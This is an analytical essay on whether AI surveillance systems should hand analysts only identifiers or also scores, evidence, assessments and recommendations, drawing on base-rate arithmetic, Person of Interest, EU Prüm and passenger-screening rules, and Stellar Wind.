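# Whether AI surveillance systems should output only identifiers and leave the judgment to humans

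## What a surveillance system can hand to an analyst

A surveillance system gathers records about a large number of people and picks out a few for an analyst to look at. Police forces, border agencies and intelligence services run such systems on licence plates, travel records, camera footage and social media posts. The designers of a system have to decide what the analyst will see. The system can pass on only an identifier, such as a name, a number, a licence plate or a face match, or it can add what it has computed about the person, such as a score, a reason, a written judgment or advice on what to do next. Under one proposal, it would pass on only the identifier and leave the judgment to humans.

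### From data to action

The first thing a surveillance system can give an analyst is data. FedScoop's *ICE awards contested, controversial surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters* reports that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has awarded a $125 million contract for a service that continuously watches 1 million people and sends alerts about them. When ICE asked companies what they could provide, it listed court files, social media posts, international travel, geolocation, property and supply chain records, and any proprietary data the contractor held. The stated aim is to spot crime and fraud before they happen.

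A model, which is a program that has learned patterns from past cases, then scores each person by how closely their records resemble what the agency is looking for. The system flags the people who score above a threshold and does nothing about the rest. An analyst receives an output about each flagged person and reviews it by opening other databases, reading the file and perhaps calling a colleague, then either drops the matter or passes it on. The person who then acts is often not the analyst. The action may be a traffic stop, an interview, a search or a refusal at the border.

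Intelligence agencies draw this sequence as a cycle that runs from a decision-maker's priorities through collection, processing, analysis and dissemination, and back to the decision-maker. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for Intelligence Analysis* (Blanchard and Taddeo, 2023) defines flagging as the system marking an item for a human analyst's attention, and treats ordering material by priority as part of producing intelligence. On that view, a system that sorts its flags by urgency has already done some of the analyst's work, even if it gives no explanation.

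Some systems, such as license plate readers, don't produce scores. A plate reader photographs passing cars and checks each plate against a "hotlist" of stolen vehicles, wanted drivers and missing persons. In San Jose, California, 474 of these cameras took more than 360 million images in 2024, and about 0.25 percent of them matched a hotlist, according to a lawsuit described in Reason's *San Jose's 'Creepy' and 'Deeply Intrusive' ALPR Camera System Is Unconstitutional* (2026). The plaintiffs want a court to curb the system and chose the figure to show how little of the data is useful. That is still about 900,000 matching images a year, or 2,500 a day, though one stolen car may account for many of them.

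A hotlist match and a model's flag can look identical on a screen, since each may consist of only a plate number. But somebody put the stolen car on the hotlist and could say why. When a model flags a driver because of her travel pattern, there may be nobody who chose her and no reason on file. The proposal to hand over only an identifier is therefore fairly modest for hotlist matches but much more demanding for model flags.

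Agencies let machines do the selecting because people are bad at it. *The Dawn of Robot Surveillance*, a report by Stanley (2019) for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), cites US Justice Department experts who found that most people's attention falls below an acceptable level after 20 minutes of watching monitors. Most recorded video therefore went unwatched, and examining people remained much more expensive than recording them.

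### Terms for right and wrong flags

In an invented example, a port screens 100,000 drivers in a month, 100 of whom are carrying contraband. The base rate is the share of screened people the system is meant to find, here one in a thousand. The system flags 400 drivers, and 60 of them are smugglers. The other 340 are false positives, people flagged by mistake. Precision is the share of flagged people the system is meant to find, here 60 out of 400, or 15 percent. The remaining 40 smugglers scored below the threshold and drove on.

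If the port raises the threshold, the analysts get fewer flags and, with a decent model, a larger share of them are correct, but more smugglers get through. Lowering it does the reverse. Someone has to set the threshold, and the analyst who receives the flags may never learn what it is.

Automation bias is the human tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine did not report. An analyst shows it by accepting one of the 340 false positives because the system is usually worth relying on, and an officer shows it by ignoring an obviously overloaded van because the system did not flag it.

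### One driver, five outputs

Suppose one of the 400 is Ruth Penhallow, who takes a white van through the port most weeks. The system has scored her at 0.91, above the threshold of 0.80. She travels at night because she collects cut flowers for a wholesaler, but that fact isn't in any database the system reads. The designers could show the analyst any of the following.

| Output | What the analyst sees |
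|---|---|
| Identifier only | Ruth Penhallow, and her plate number |
| Identifier with rank or score | Ruth Penhallow. Score 0.91, 37th of 400 |
| Identifier with the evidence | Ruth Penhallow. Eleven crossings in six weeks, nine after midnight; two within ten minutes of a van that police later seized |
| Written assessment | Ruth Penhallow. Travel pattern consistent with a paid courier for a smuggling group; probably a driver, not an organiser |
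| Recommended action | Ruth Penhallow. Stop and search the van at its next crossing |

With identifier-only output, the analyst receives Penhallow's identity but no score, rank, reason or recommendation, and must find out anything else separately.

The score is already an assessment, an output that gives the system's conclusion about a person, but it reduces that conclusion to a single number that is easy to misread. A score of 0.91 can be read as a 91 percent chance that Penhallow is a smuggler only if someone has compared the model's past scores with what searches found. Her rank, 37th of 400, places her among this month's flagged drivers but does not show how many of those drivers are guilty.

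Evidence is harder to classify. The van's crossings are facts the analyst can check, and an analyst who wonders about the late hours may well think of the flower market. But the system used some rule to select those facts from everything on record. If Penhallow also made forty uneventful daytime trips last year, the analyst will not know that from this screen.

A written assessment adds an account of who she is. The analyst can read it in a few seconds, but checking it takes as long as before. A recommended action leaves the analyst only to accept or reject it. The five outputs don't have to build on each other in this order. For example, a barrier that turns red when Penhallow's van approaches gives an instruction without a score, evidence or assessment.

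Real systems fall at several of these points. In September 2025 an officer pulled over Grace Knowles, who was driving from northern Virginia to Florida, ostensibly for staying too long in the left lane. Tom's Guide's *Police are using AI to track where you drive* takes her account from an ACLU report. She said the officer turned out to be an FBI agent working on trafficking, and he told her that a system had flagged her plate for suspicious travel patterns. His screen showed a map of her movements with photographs of her plate. He doubted that she had been to New Orleans because the system had no sighting of her car there, so she showed him a museum pamphlet. This is one driver's account, and the ACLU did not identify the software. If it is accurate, the agent saw much more than an identifier and still mistook a gap in camera coverage for evidence against what she told him.

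The British Home Office has a system called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, which ranks cases, and other tools that summarise asylum interviews. This description comes from UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*, which relies on the Guardian's account of a report by the campaign group Open Rights Group. The Home Office replied that trained specialists make the asylum decisions. Open Rights Group's announcement of its findings, *New report*, complained of "near total secrecy", with officials citing national security to refuse or redact disclosures. Intelligence services are even more secretive, and outsiders mostly cannot find out what their analysts see on the screen. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* concludes only that the services' software can "likely" analyse sentiment, map relationships, predict movement and identify targets.

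### The Machine in *Person of Interest*

The best-known identifier-only design is the Machine in *Person of Interest*, a crime drama that CBS broadcast from 2011 to 2016. In the show, a programmer named Harold Finch builds the Machine for the US government after the attacks of September 11, 2001. It takes in phone calls, emails, location data and camera footage, predicts acts of violence, and outputs a Social Security number without indicating whether that person is the victim or the perpetrator. PopMatters' *This Is the Next World* points out that this omission drives most of the early plots, because Finch and his partner John Reese, a former CIA officer, have to follow the person to find out.

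The Machine holds much more information than it outputs. Person of Interest Wiki's *The Machine*, a reference page kept by fans, describes it classifying each person as a perpetrator or a victim. In one episode, the screen shows that it assesses perpetrators under the headings of motivation, predisposition and capability, and victims under locatability and defensibility. Finch built the system to withhold this assessment because he wants a human to decide another person's fate.

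The Machine sends out numbers by two routes. If it predicts terrorism, it inserts the number into an FBI or NSA report without identifying the source, which some of the agents who act on it call "Research". Ordinary murders count as "irrelevant" to the government, and Finch gets those numbers through a payphone, in a code made of library book titles. The routes slightly undercut the design of giving only a number, because an agent who finds one in a national security report also learns that the matter concerns national security.

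The January 2014 episode "4C" shows how a number alone can mislead an analyst. Reese has quit and is flying to Europe on a plane that the Machine arranged for him to catch. A message on another passenger's phone points him to seat 4C, where he finds Owen Matthews, the creator of an online black market, whom US marshals are escorting to testify. The ISA, the intelligence unit that handles the terrorism numbers, has received Matthews's number. According to Person of Interest Wiki's *4C*, the ISA had been skimming 30 percent from his business and would be embarrassed if he talked. Its people take the number as a warning about his testimony and send an assassin. Finch recalls that he built the Machine to prevent national tragedies, not national embarrassments, and works out that it had predicted a different threat. A drug cartel was going to crash the plane, with everyone aboard, to be sure of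 killing Matthews.

The number was correct, and so was its label as a matter of national security. But it came without a reason, so the recipients assumed the one that already worried them. One more sentence, explaining that somebody meant to bring down the plane, would have given them reason to protect Matthews rather than target him, though an agency with that much to hide might still not have done so. The Machine's remedy was to get a better-disposed human onto the flight, but it gave him only a seat number.

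None of this is evidence about real systems, because the writers decided that the ISA would misread the number and that Finch and Reese would eventually read theirs correctly each week. They also made the Machine almost always right, so its users rarely see a false positive outside the occasional plot about a virus, and they gave each number a small team with days to spend on it. A port with 400 flags a month and a precision of 15 percent has neither advantage. The series is still an unusually clean thought experiment, because it holds the quality of the prediction fixed and varies only what people get to see. Its third season introduces a rival system, Samaritan, whose operators can see all the data it gathers and every conclusion it reaches.

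### Why the choice is live now

For a long time, designers had fewer kinds of output to choose from. Plate readers returned matches. Statistical models could produce scores, for instance for fraud or the risk of reoffending, but not an account of a person. In 2019, vendors claimed that their video software could detect loiterers, abandoned bags and people walking the wrong way. The software could raise an alarm for any of these, but it could not have written the paragraph about Ruth Penhallow.

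Language models, which generate text, and vision-language models, which also take in images, can give an analyst written summaries and descriptions. Blanchard and Taddeo (2023) list summaries for analysts among the uses of language models. For video, *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models* (Stanley, 2025) contrasts older programs, each laboriously trained to recognize a narrow set of objects, with new ones that describe whole scenes and comment on a person's emotional state or even social class. An operator can ask in plain English for an alert whenever someone is "behaving suspiciously", and the model determines what counts as suspicious. Stanley put the cost of analysing video this way at roughly ten cents an hour. He also reported that when the trade analysts IPVM tested one such product, some results were very impressive and others very bad. That was in early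 2025, a long time ago for this technology, but his worry also applies to better models, because people may stop double-checking a tool that is usually right, and its mistakes can then lead to false accusations.

Plate readers have moved the same way. They used to help police find a car already connected with a crime, but newer software generates suspects from patterns of movement, according to Tom's Hardware's *Police reportedly pulling motorists over because AI algorithms deem their driving patterns*, which draws on the same ACLU research that includes Knowles's stop. It is doubtful whether such patterns predict much about any one person. Blanchard and Taddeo found commentators mostly pessimistic about forecasting events such as terrorist attacks below the level of whole populations. Software has become much better at writing about suspects, but nobody has shown a matching improvement in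 picking the right ones. A language model will write a fluent paragraph on Penhallow whether the score it is given is good or worthless.

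## The case for handing over only a name

Five arguments support giving the analyst only Ruth Penhallow's name, the fifth of which arose recently with language models. The arguments rest on different premises, so a designer can accept one and reject the rest.

### Independence

An analyst given only a name must start with the records and work towards her own answer, whereas one who also reads the system's assessment, "probably a driver, not an organiser", starts with an answer and looks for reasons to doubt it. The argument also depends on the premise that two judgments are worth more than one only if they can be wrong independently of each other.

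In the port example, the system flagged 400 drivers, 60 of them smugglers. Suppose an analyst who investigates properly keeps 80 percent of the smugglers and clears 80 percent of the innocent drivers. She passes on 116 people, 48 of them smugglers, and precision rises from 15 percent to 41 percent. If she instead reads the system's verdicts first, passes on half the files unchecked because the verdicts sound convincing, and investigates the other half, she passes on 258 people, 54 of them smugglers, and precision is 21 percent. She catches six more smugglers than in the first case, but sends 136 more innocent drivers to be searched.

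But hiding the verdict gives the analyst no new evidence. If she opens the crossing records the model scored, she will see the same nine crossings after midnight and may well make the same mistake. To find out about the flower market, she has to call somebody. To make a usefully independent judgment, she needs separate evidence and time to examine it.

If the scores are any good, hiding them also deprives the reviewer of a guide to where to look first, because a driver who scored 0.99 and one who scored 0.81 look the same on her screen. It takes experiments to find out whether people judge better without the score.

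### Responsibility

When a border officer takes Penhallow's van apart, she will want to know why, and somebody ought to be able to tell her. If the system recommended the search, the officer can truthfully give that as his reason. Penhallow can't get any further explanation, because she cannot cross-examine a model and the officer never had a view of his own. If the screen showed only her name, he has no recommendation to cite and must have found some ground for the search himself. A supervisor or a court can then ask him what it was and whether he considered an innocent explanation.

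On this argument, a decision belongs to whoever has to give the reasons for it. But the port made two decisions about Penhallow. Someone chose a model and a threshold that picked 400 drivers out of 100,000, and then the officer chose to search her van. The officer cannot explain the first decision. If Penhallow asks why he investigated her rather than the driver behind her, he can only tell her that her name came up. An identifier-only system can therefore leave a junior officer answerable for a selection he could not examine, while the people who built and tuned the system answer for nothing. A bare name does force him to supply a reason, but he is free to give a poor one, such as writing "suspicious travel pattern" on the form.

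The argument for handing over only a name holds only if the agency records why the system flagged each person and appoints someone to defend those reasons, and that defender would need to see much more than a name.

### Limits on abuse

An official who wants to keep track of a former wife or a journalist needs a system that lets him type in a name and read the results. He can't do this with a system that accepts no queries and outputs only the names of people who meet a fixed test.

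Jonathan Nolan, who created *Person of Interest*, has said that he designed the Machine partly with its owners' potential abuses in mind. In *How TV’s “Person of Interest” Helps Us Understand the Surveillance Society*, an October 2013 interview in Smithsonian magazine, he described wondering how anyone could build such a thing conscientiously, and what would stop its owners from using it to eliminate political rivals or categorize Americans by their political leanings. He thought the "simplest answer" was a black box that absorbed all the information and put out only the right answers. Gizmodo's *What makes the Machine on Person of Interest a science fiction rarity* quotes him at Comic-Con explaining that Finch's solution was to build an AI that could discern criminal intent "and then lock it completely away".

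The Machine owed much to Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon data-mining programme, but Nolan pitched the idea by comparing it to Gmail. According to TIME's *The Real Government Data-Mining Program Behind the Machine on Person of Interest*, he argued that advertisements based on the content of people's email shocked them at first but soon stopped bothering them, because a machine was doing the reading. The comparison makes the Machine seem more benign than it is, because Gmail's software showed an advertisement to the person whose email it had read, whereas the Machine sends that person's number to armed strangers.

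A black box that outputs only names stops officers from browsing through people's data. It does much less to stop an agency from sorting people by politics, because that requires only a list of names. Whoever defines the target can change it from smugglers to strike organisers, and the officers who receive the names will not notice, since they see only names in both cases. If the system also displayed its reasons, the officers would at least see what they were taking part in.

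Security researchers have made a related objection to client-side scanning, in which software searches the content of a person's own phone and reveals something to the authorities only when it finds targeted material. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) argue in *Bugs in our Pockets* that such software can fail, that people can evade it and that its operators can abuse it. Limiting what the software reveals does not reduce how much it searches, and they see serious risks to privacy and security for everyone, including people whose phones would reveal little or nothing because they contain no match.

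Cryptography offers a stricter version of the black box, in which the limit does not depend on anybody's good behaviour. Suppose a gang has robbed three banks and the police want to know which phones were near all three. They could collect every number that nearby masts recorded and compare the lists, but almost all of those numbers belong to bystanders. HuffPost's *Is Data Hoarding Necessary for Lawful Surveillance?* gives the example of 149,999 innocent phone users whose numbers the FBI would gather to catch one pair of bandits. Private set intersection keeps the lists encrypted while computers compare them, and reveals only the numbers that appear on every list. *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford, 2016) presents practical protocols and experimental evidence that agencies can find unknown targets this way while protecting innocent people's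 privacy.

This encryption is probably the best technical answer to the fear that police will browse the data, since they cannot read what they never decrypt. But it does not improve the questions they ask. "Which phones were at all three banks?" has a definite answer, while a model's guess about who drives like a smuggler is just as doubtful with encryption as without it.

### How European police exchange fingerprints

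The closest real counterpart to the Machine's limited output comes from the EU's Prüm rules, under which police forces search one another's fingerprint and DNA databases. Under the original rules, a force that sent a print abroad got back a "hit" or a "no-hit". The UK government's *Prüm Business and Implementation Case* explains that the force could not tell from a hit alone whose print it was. Once scientists had verified the match, the force could choose to ask for the person's details.

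The European Parliament and Council's *Prüm II Regulation* (2024) keeps this order and extends it to faces. The steps for a burglar's fingerprint on a window are as follows.

1. An officer starts a search as part of a particular case. The force records the purpose of the search and the kind of person it concerns, such as a suspect or a victim.
2. A central router sends the print to other countries' databases, which compare it automatically with the prints they hold.
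3. The reply gives a match or no match, some reference numbers and any matching print. It contains no name, nor anything else that directly identifies the person. If several prints match, the router can rank them by closeness.
4. A qualified member of staff compares the prints by hand. If she confirms the match, her force sends the other country a description of the facts and the offence, so that its officials can judge whether the request is proportionate.
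5. An official in the other country decides whether to release a set of "core data", normally within 48 hours. It includes the person's name, date of birth and nationality, and the offence for which the police took the print.

People therefore make four decisions: whether to search, whether the match is real, whether to ask for the personal data and whether to release it. Forces must also keep their recorded justifications for three years so that someone can later check whether a search was lawful. These rules meet most of the conditions on which the responsibility argument depends.

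Finch learns who a person is before he has any evidence, whereas a fingerprint examiner under Prüm has the evidence before knowing whose it is. Prüm's order works because the examiner needs only the two prints. An analyst who wants to know why Penhallow travels at night can't learn much without finding out who she is. The burglary search also starts with a crime that has already happened, while the port's system starts with everyone who crosses.

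The rules also allow very large searches. When a country first connects to the router, it compares every DNA profile in its database with every profile in the other countries' databases. Withholding names limits what officers learn about people, but the computers may still search everyone on file.

### Modesty

A model can learn that Penhallow's crossings resemble those of past couriers, but not that she is collecting flowers. The argument is that a system that can find a pattern but not its meaning should output only what it can support and leave the interpretation to people who can ask questions. Nolan also told Smithsonian in 2013 that a machine able to deduce a person's motives would have to be at least as smart as a person, and that this was the part of his show that remained science fiction.

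That premise is weaker now that language models can write plausible accounts of people's motives, and a rule based on what machines cannot do needs checking whenever they improve. In Penhallow's case, though, the obstacle is a missing fact. A more capable model reading the same crossings would also lack that fact, although it might do better at listing the innocent explanations.

A more serious weakness is that a bare name leaves out the system's doubts along with its verdict, so it isn't especially modest. A modest output about Penhallow would read something like "Eleven crossings, nine after midnight, reason unknown; about one in seven drivers flagged this month was smuggling". The ISA's staff in "4C" received a number with no claim about motive, and they assumed a wrong motive themselves. Modesty is a good reason to leave out a guess that Penhallow is a paid courier, but a poor reason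 to leave out the crossings.

### Written assessments and persuasion

The newest argument is that a written assessment may sway its reader whether or not it is right. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how persuasive language models have become. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI trying to persuade them, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders ranged from members of the public to 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and been paid to research them.

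The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI systems beat them by another 4.6. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This helped a little, but the AI still led by 4.1 points. In a separate fundraising test, an AI raised the average donation from a £1 bonus by 21 pence, while professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

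The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' speed and message length. Its output fell from about 37 checkable claims per conversation to about 12. Across the experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader, human or AI, had made things up had almost no relation to the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

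Hackenburg and colleagues tested online volunteers, not analysts. The volunteers gave opinions on policy, with no file to check and no penalty for being wrong, and the AI had instructions to persuade them. An analyst reading about Penhallow has a duty to get it right and usually reads a text rather than arguing with an AI. The effects also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers asked again five to ten months later, but an officer who searches the van this afternoon would act before they had faded.

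The results suggest that long assessments are the ones to worry about. The one-line verdict on Penhallow contains two or three claims, but a ten-page profile, produced in seconds, could contain a hundred, and no analyst with 400 flags will check them all. This is a good reason to keep assessments short enough for the analyst to check, but it does not justify requiring the system to give only a name.

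Other experiments come closer to an analyst's task, and their results are mixed on whether the prose does harm. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of how plausible various answers to common-sense questions were, and found that reasons written by a language model shifted those ratings, even though people hardly need help with common sense. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), some people who revised their answers after reading an AI's analysis explained that they had treated it as an expert. Others may have changed their minds because the text dwelt on a bad outcome and made overlooking it seem risky, an effect that is easy to produce in anyone whose job is preventing attacks. Yet the participants' average accuracy rose from 45.7 percent to 57.5 percent.

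The strongest evidence against withholding an AI's written explanation comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026). In the study, people answered questions from the American law school admission test with help from an AI that was right 60 percent of the time. Those who saw only the AI's answer, which is close to a bare output, scored 48.5 percent, while those who also read its explanation scored 72.5 percent. The people who read the explanation were also better than the other groups at rejecting the AI's wrong answers, though they did so less than half the time.

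I would expect some of that benefit to disappear at the port, however.

A reader can check the explanation for a law school test question using only the question itself, but the fact that would clear Penhallow isn't in the material the reader has.

### Where the arguments conflict

The five arguments differ on what the analyst should see. The argument from independence requires hiding the system's conclusion, at least until she has reached her own, but she can still see the crossing records. The arguments about modesty and persuasion are reasons to avoid confident prose, but they allow plain facts. The argument from responsibility requires showing her evidence, since nobody can defend a decision without it. Only the argument about limiting abuse supports withholding the records, which would keep her from browsing them but also prevent her from checking the system's work.

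American agencies faced a version of this problem after September 11, 2001. Under a secret programme called Stellar Wind, the National Security Agency (NSA) collected communications data in bulk and sent the FBI "tippers", leads that suggested a link to terrorism inside the United States. The Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Report shows doubts about value of NSA* describes the findings of a review by five agencies' inspectors general. FBI agents had to scrutinise the leads without learning what they were based on, and were instructed to keep them out of legal proceedings. Some agents were uneasy because they could not tell what the information was or how it fitted their rules.

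In 2004 the FBI's lawyers checked a sample of leads from the programme's first years and found that 1.2 percent had made a significant contribution, meaning that they helped to identify a terrorist, deport a suspected one or develop an informant. A later review of leads from the wiretapping part of the programme, covering August 2004 to January 2006, found none that had helped the FBI's counterterrorism work. These figures don't prove that secrecy was to blame. The NSA may simply have picked the wrong people, and explaining its reasons to the FBI would not have changed that. But an agent who could see that the reason for a lead was weak might have dropped it sooner.

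The NSA had handed over very little about each person, so FBI agents had to find out more for themselves. emptywheel's blog post *Did FBI Stall an IG Review of Innocent Americans* quotes the inspectors' finding that the FBI investigated many people in the United States who turned out to have no connection to terrorism. The FBI collected and kept personal details about the users of the phone numbers and email addresses, which could include their home addresses, workplaces and records of foreign travel.

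One way to ease the conflict is to keep the reasons from the analyst but let somebody outside the chain, such as a judge or an inspector, see them. Stellar Wind had only a little of this oversight. In 2004 Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, the chief judge of the court that approves intelligence wiretaps, barred the Justice Department from using an American's phone number or email address in an ordinary warrant application if it had appeared in the programme's reports. Her order applied the independence argument by making an exception if the FBI had become interested in the number or address independently, or inevitably would have. But the Justice Department's top intelligence lawyer had discovered the programme only because he noticed strange wording in a warrant application, and the White House would not let Kollar-Kotelly keep a copy of the letter explaining why the programme was legal.

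## What a bare name already tells the analyst

Like the FBI agents who received Stellar Wind's leads, the analyst at the port does not know why the system picked Ruth Penhallow. But receiving her name means that she scored above a threshold somebody chose, which is already a conclusion about her.

Hiding the score removes only part of the assessment, because the analyst still learns that the score was above the threshold for listing a name, though not how far above. This is called coarsening, which means replacing a detailed signal, such as a probability, with a cruder one, such as "above the threshold". A name would carry no assessment only if the system listed everybody or drew names at random.

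### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the amount by which a flag should change the analyst's mind:

P(threat | flag) = P(flag | threat) × P(threat) ÷ P(flag)

The vertical bar means "given". The left side is the chance that a person is a threat given that the system has flagged them, which is called precision. The right side contains the share of real threats the system flags, the base rate, and the share of all people it flags, rightly or wrongly.

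Suppose a system screens 10,000,000 people, of whom 100 are real threats. It catches 90 percent of the threats and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everybody else.

- It flags 90 of the 100 threats.
- It flags 0.1 percent of the other 9,999,900 people, or about 10,000.
- The list therefore has about 10,090 names, and 90 of them belong on it.

Precision is 90 out of 10,090, or about 0.9 percent. The formula gives the same answer: 0.9 × 0.00001 ÷ 0.001009 = 0.0089.

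If one person in 100,000 is a threat, and a system catches 90 percent of threats and wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand, a flag raises the chance that someone is a threat from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 112. The flag is strong evidence, because it multiplies that chance by nearly 900, but about 111 of every 112 flagged people are still innocent. Somebody who hears only the system's detection and false-alarm rates will probably expect most of its flags to be right, a mistake psychologists call base-rate neglect.

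Precision also depends on how common threats are in the population being screened. If the same software screened a population with 10,000 threats in it, it would flag 9,000 of them and about 9,990 other people, for a precision of 47 percent. A vendor can't promise a precision figure without knowing how common the targets are where the agency will use the product, and hardly anybody knows that for terrorism.

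### Two groups on one list

The 10,090 people did not all get the same score. Suppose 90 of them scored very high, and half of those are real threats.

| Group | People | Real threats | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high scores | 90 | 45 | 50% |
| Other scores above the threshold | 10,000 | 45 | 0.45% |
| The list the analyst sees | 10,090 | 90 | 0.9% |

Identifier-only output makes the two groups look the same. An analyst with time to investigate 90 people could have started with the top scores and found 45 threats. If she has to pick 90 names at random, she can expect to find fewer than one threat. To find 45, she would have to investigate about 5,000 people, half the list.

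The loss is this large only because the example assumes that the scores rank people accurately. If a model selects the right people for the list but its scores above the threshold are noise, the analyst loses no useful information when those scores are hidden.

The missing score also makes it harder for the analyst to weigh what she finds herself. Suppose she discovers that a flagged man made a type of payment that is 20 times as common among real threats as among other people. If he is one of the 90 with very high scores, the chance that he is a threat rises from 50 percent to about 95 percent. If he is one of the other 10,000, it rises from 0.45 percent to about 8 percent, so he is still probably innocent.

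If she knew only the precision of the whole list, she could work out an average answer of about 15 percent. Without that figure she has to guess. If she assumes that about half of all flags are right, she will treat the payment as almost conclusive, and among the 10,000 she will be wrong eleven times out of twelve.

Even these sums are valid only if the model had not already counted the payment, and she cannot tell that from a bare name. If it had, the payment helped to put the man on the list, and she would be counting it twice.

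### The threshold as a hidden judgment

The system's designers could have set a higher threshold that flagged only the 90 people with very high scores. The analyst would then have received the names of 45 threats and 45 innocent people. The lower threshold adds 45 threats and 9,955 innocent people. Whoever chose it decided, perhaps without calculating the ratio, that finding one more threat justifies investigating about 221 more innocent people.

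That decision may be reasonable if an investigation means a five-minute database search, and outrageous if it means a raid at dawn. It depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and who suffers it, which Bayes' rule can't determine. As at the port, a human makes this judgment, but it is the designer rather than the analyst.

Changing the threshold shifts work between the system and the analyst. At the higher setting, the system dismisses 55 of the 100 threats before any person looks, and the analyst receives a list so short and so often right that she has little left to decide. At the lower setting, it dismisses only 10 threats, and she has to decide about 10,090 people. If the designer raised the threshold overnight, each name on the list would have a 50 percent chance of being a real threat instead of 0.9 percent, and nothing on the screen would show the change.

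German police made a choice of this kind after a trial of face recognition at Berlin's Südkreuz station. In the first phase, each of the three systems found, on average, only 68.5 percent of the people it was looking for. A combination of all three had a false-match rate of 0.67 percent, or 670 false matches for every 100,000 passers-by. In their final report, the police leaned towards the combination because it would probably find more wanted people, and accepted that it would probably produce more false matches. An officer who received one of those matches would have no sign that his superiors had accepted more false matches in order to find more people.

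### How Europe screens air passengers

EU countries had until May 2018 to set up a system that screens air passengers by their booking records. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020) describes how it works.

1. Airlines send their booking records to a Passenger Information Unit, a special office in each country, 24 to 48 hours before departure. A record can include the route, contact details, method of payment, seat and luggage.
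2. The unit's software compares the records with lists of wanted people and objects, and with targeting rules. A rule might pick out passengers who bought a ticket at the last moment, in cash, for a route that drug traffickers use.
3. A member of staff reviews every match and either confirms or discards it.
4. The unit sends the confirmed matches to the police, customs or another agency, which decides what to do.

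The staff at the third step see much more than a name. They compare everything in the booking with the entry on the wanted list, and the officers at the airport learn what kind of alert it is. German figures show why they need this information. In a reply to members of parliament, *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026), Germany's federal government reported that officers met 12,819 passengers in 2025 and confirmed they were the people on the list.

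| What the alert asked for | Passengers |
|---|---|
| An open check | 5,408 |
| Their whereabouts | 2,848 |
| Covert observation or a covert check | 2,549 |
| Arrest | 1,556 |
| Refusal of entry | 458 |

Some of these instructions are nearly opposites. An officer with only a name might arrest a man whom colleagues had been quietly following, or alert him by questioning him. The lists also include witnesses and possible victims as well as suspects, as members of the Bundestag noted in another set of questions. The Machine gave only Social Security numbers, which likewise left it unclear whether a person posed a threat or was in danger.

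One of the Commission's examples depends entirely on the reason for the flag. A unit noticed that three children were flying out of Europe alone and that their bookings did not show who would meet them. It alerted the country of arrival, where officers checked the man waiting for them and found that he was a convicted sex offender. Three bare names would have drawn the officers' attention to the children and would not have shown that somebody had to reach the airport before the plane landed. By contrast, another of the Commission's cases, a money laundering inquiry that began with travel patterns linked to one company, could presumably have waited a week.

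Even the staff who review matches sometimes don't know why a person is listed. Alerts in the Schengen Information System, Europe's largest shared list of wanted people and objects, often don't give enough detail about the offence. The law allows passenger screening only for terrorism and serious crime, so reviewers may confirm that a passenger is the person on the list and still not know whether they are allowed to pass the match on.

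Countries have dealt with this in different ways, and the approach they choose affects who makes the judgment, just as a threshold does. Some compare passengers only with the alerts most likely to concern serious crime, or leave out the Schengen list altogether, so the person who configures the software makes the decision. Their reviewers get fewer irrelevant matches, but the Commission warns that they may miss something important. Others compare passengers with every kind of alert and let reviewers decide which matches to discard, which takes far more of the reviewers' time.

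Targeting rules are similar. The Bundesregierung's *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025) reports 83 active rules in October 2025. The Federal Police had asked for 53 of them, customs for 27 and the Federal Criminal Police Office for three. One had been running since December 2021 and another for five days. The rules flagged 6,831 cases in 2024 and 4,615 in 2025, a fall of about a third, while the number of passengers rose by 15 percent. The government did not explain the fall. It seems more likely that the agencies changed their rules than that the number of suspicious travellers dropped by a third.

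### Testing the arithmetic

In 2019, automated screening flagged 0.59 percent of the passengers whose data European countries collected, and human reviewers passed 0.11 percent of the passengers on to other agencies. In 2018, the shares were 0.25 and 0.04 percent. Reviewers therefore dropped more than four-fifths of the flags in both years, so they were not approving whatever the software gave them, which is one of the main fears about human review.

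When real targets are rare, a system can flag very few people and still be wrong about nearly all of them. The system in the worked example flags 0.1 percent, and 99 percent of its flags are wrong. The shares that the European Commission took as a sign of "targeted results" are small but larger than that, so they don't show that the systems' flags are mostly right. The EDPB, the board that brings together Europe's data protection authorities, was also unconvinced by the success stories in the review, pointing out that the Commission had offered a small number of cases from a system that processes data on a mass scale.

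The two percentages also don't show that reviewers dropped the right people. If 500 of the 5,900 flagged people really were wanted, an excellent reviewer might forward all 500, along with 600 others. A reviewer who chose 1,100 people at random would forward about 93 of the wanted people and about 1,007 others. Both reviewers would forward 1,100 people, so the figure would be 0.11 percent either way.

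Germany publishes enough data to take the test further. Its system at first matched passengers mainly by name. Agence Europe's *Sophie in't Veld asks Commission about possible malfunctions* (2019) reports that the police received 1.2 million data points between August 2018 and March 2019, which led to more than 90,000 matches. The Bundesregierung's *Nutzung von Fluggastdaten beim Zoll* (2019) gives the exact count as 94,098, of which 277 were left after review. That is 0.3 percent, even lower than the precision in the worked example.

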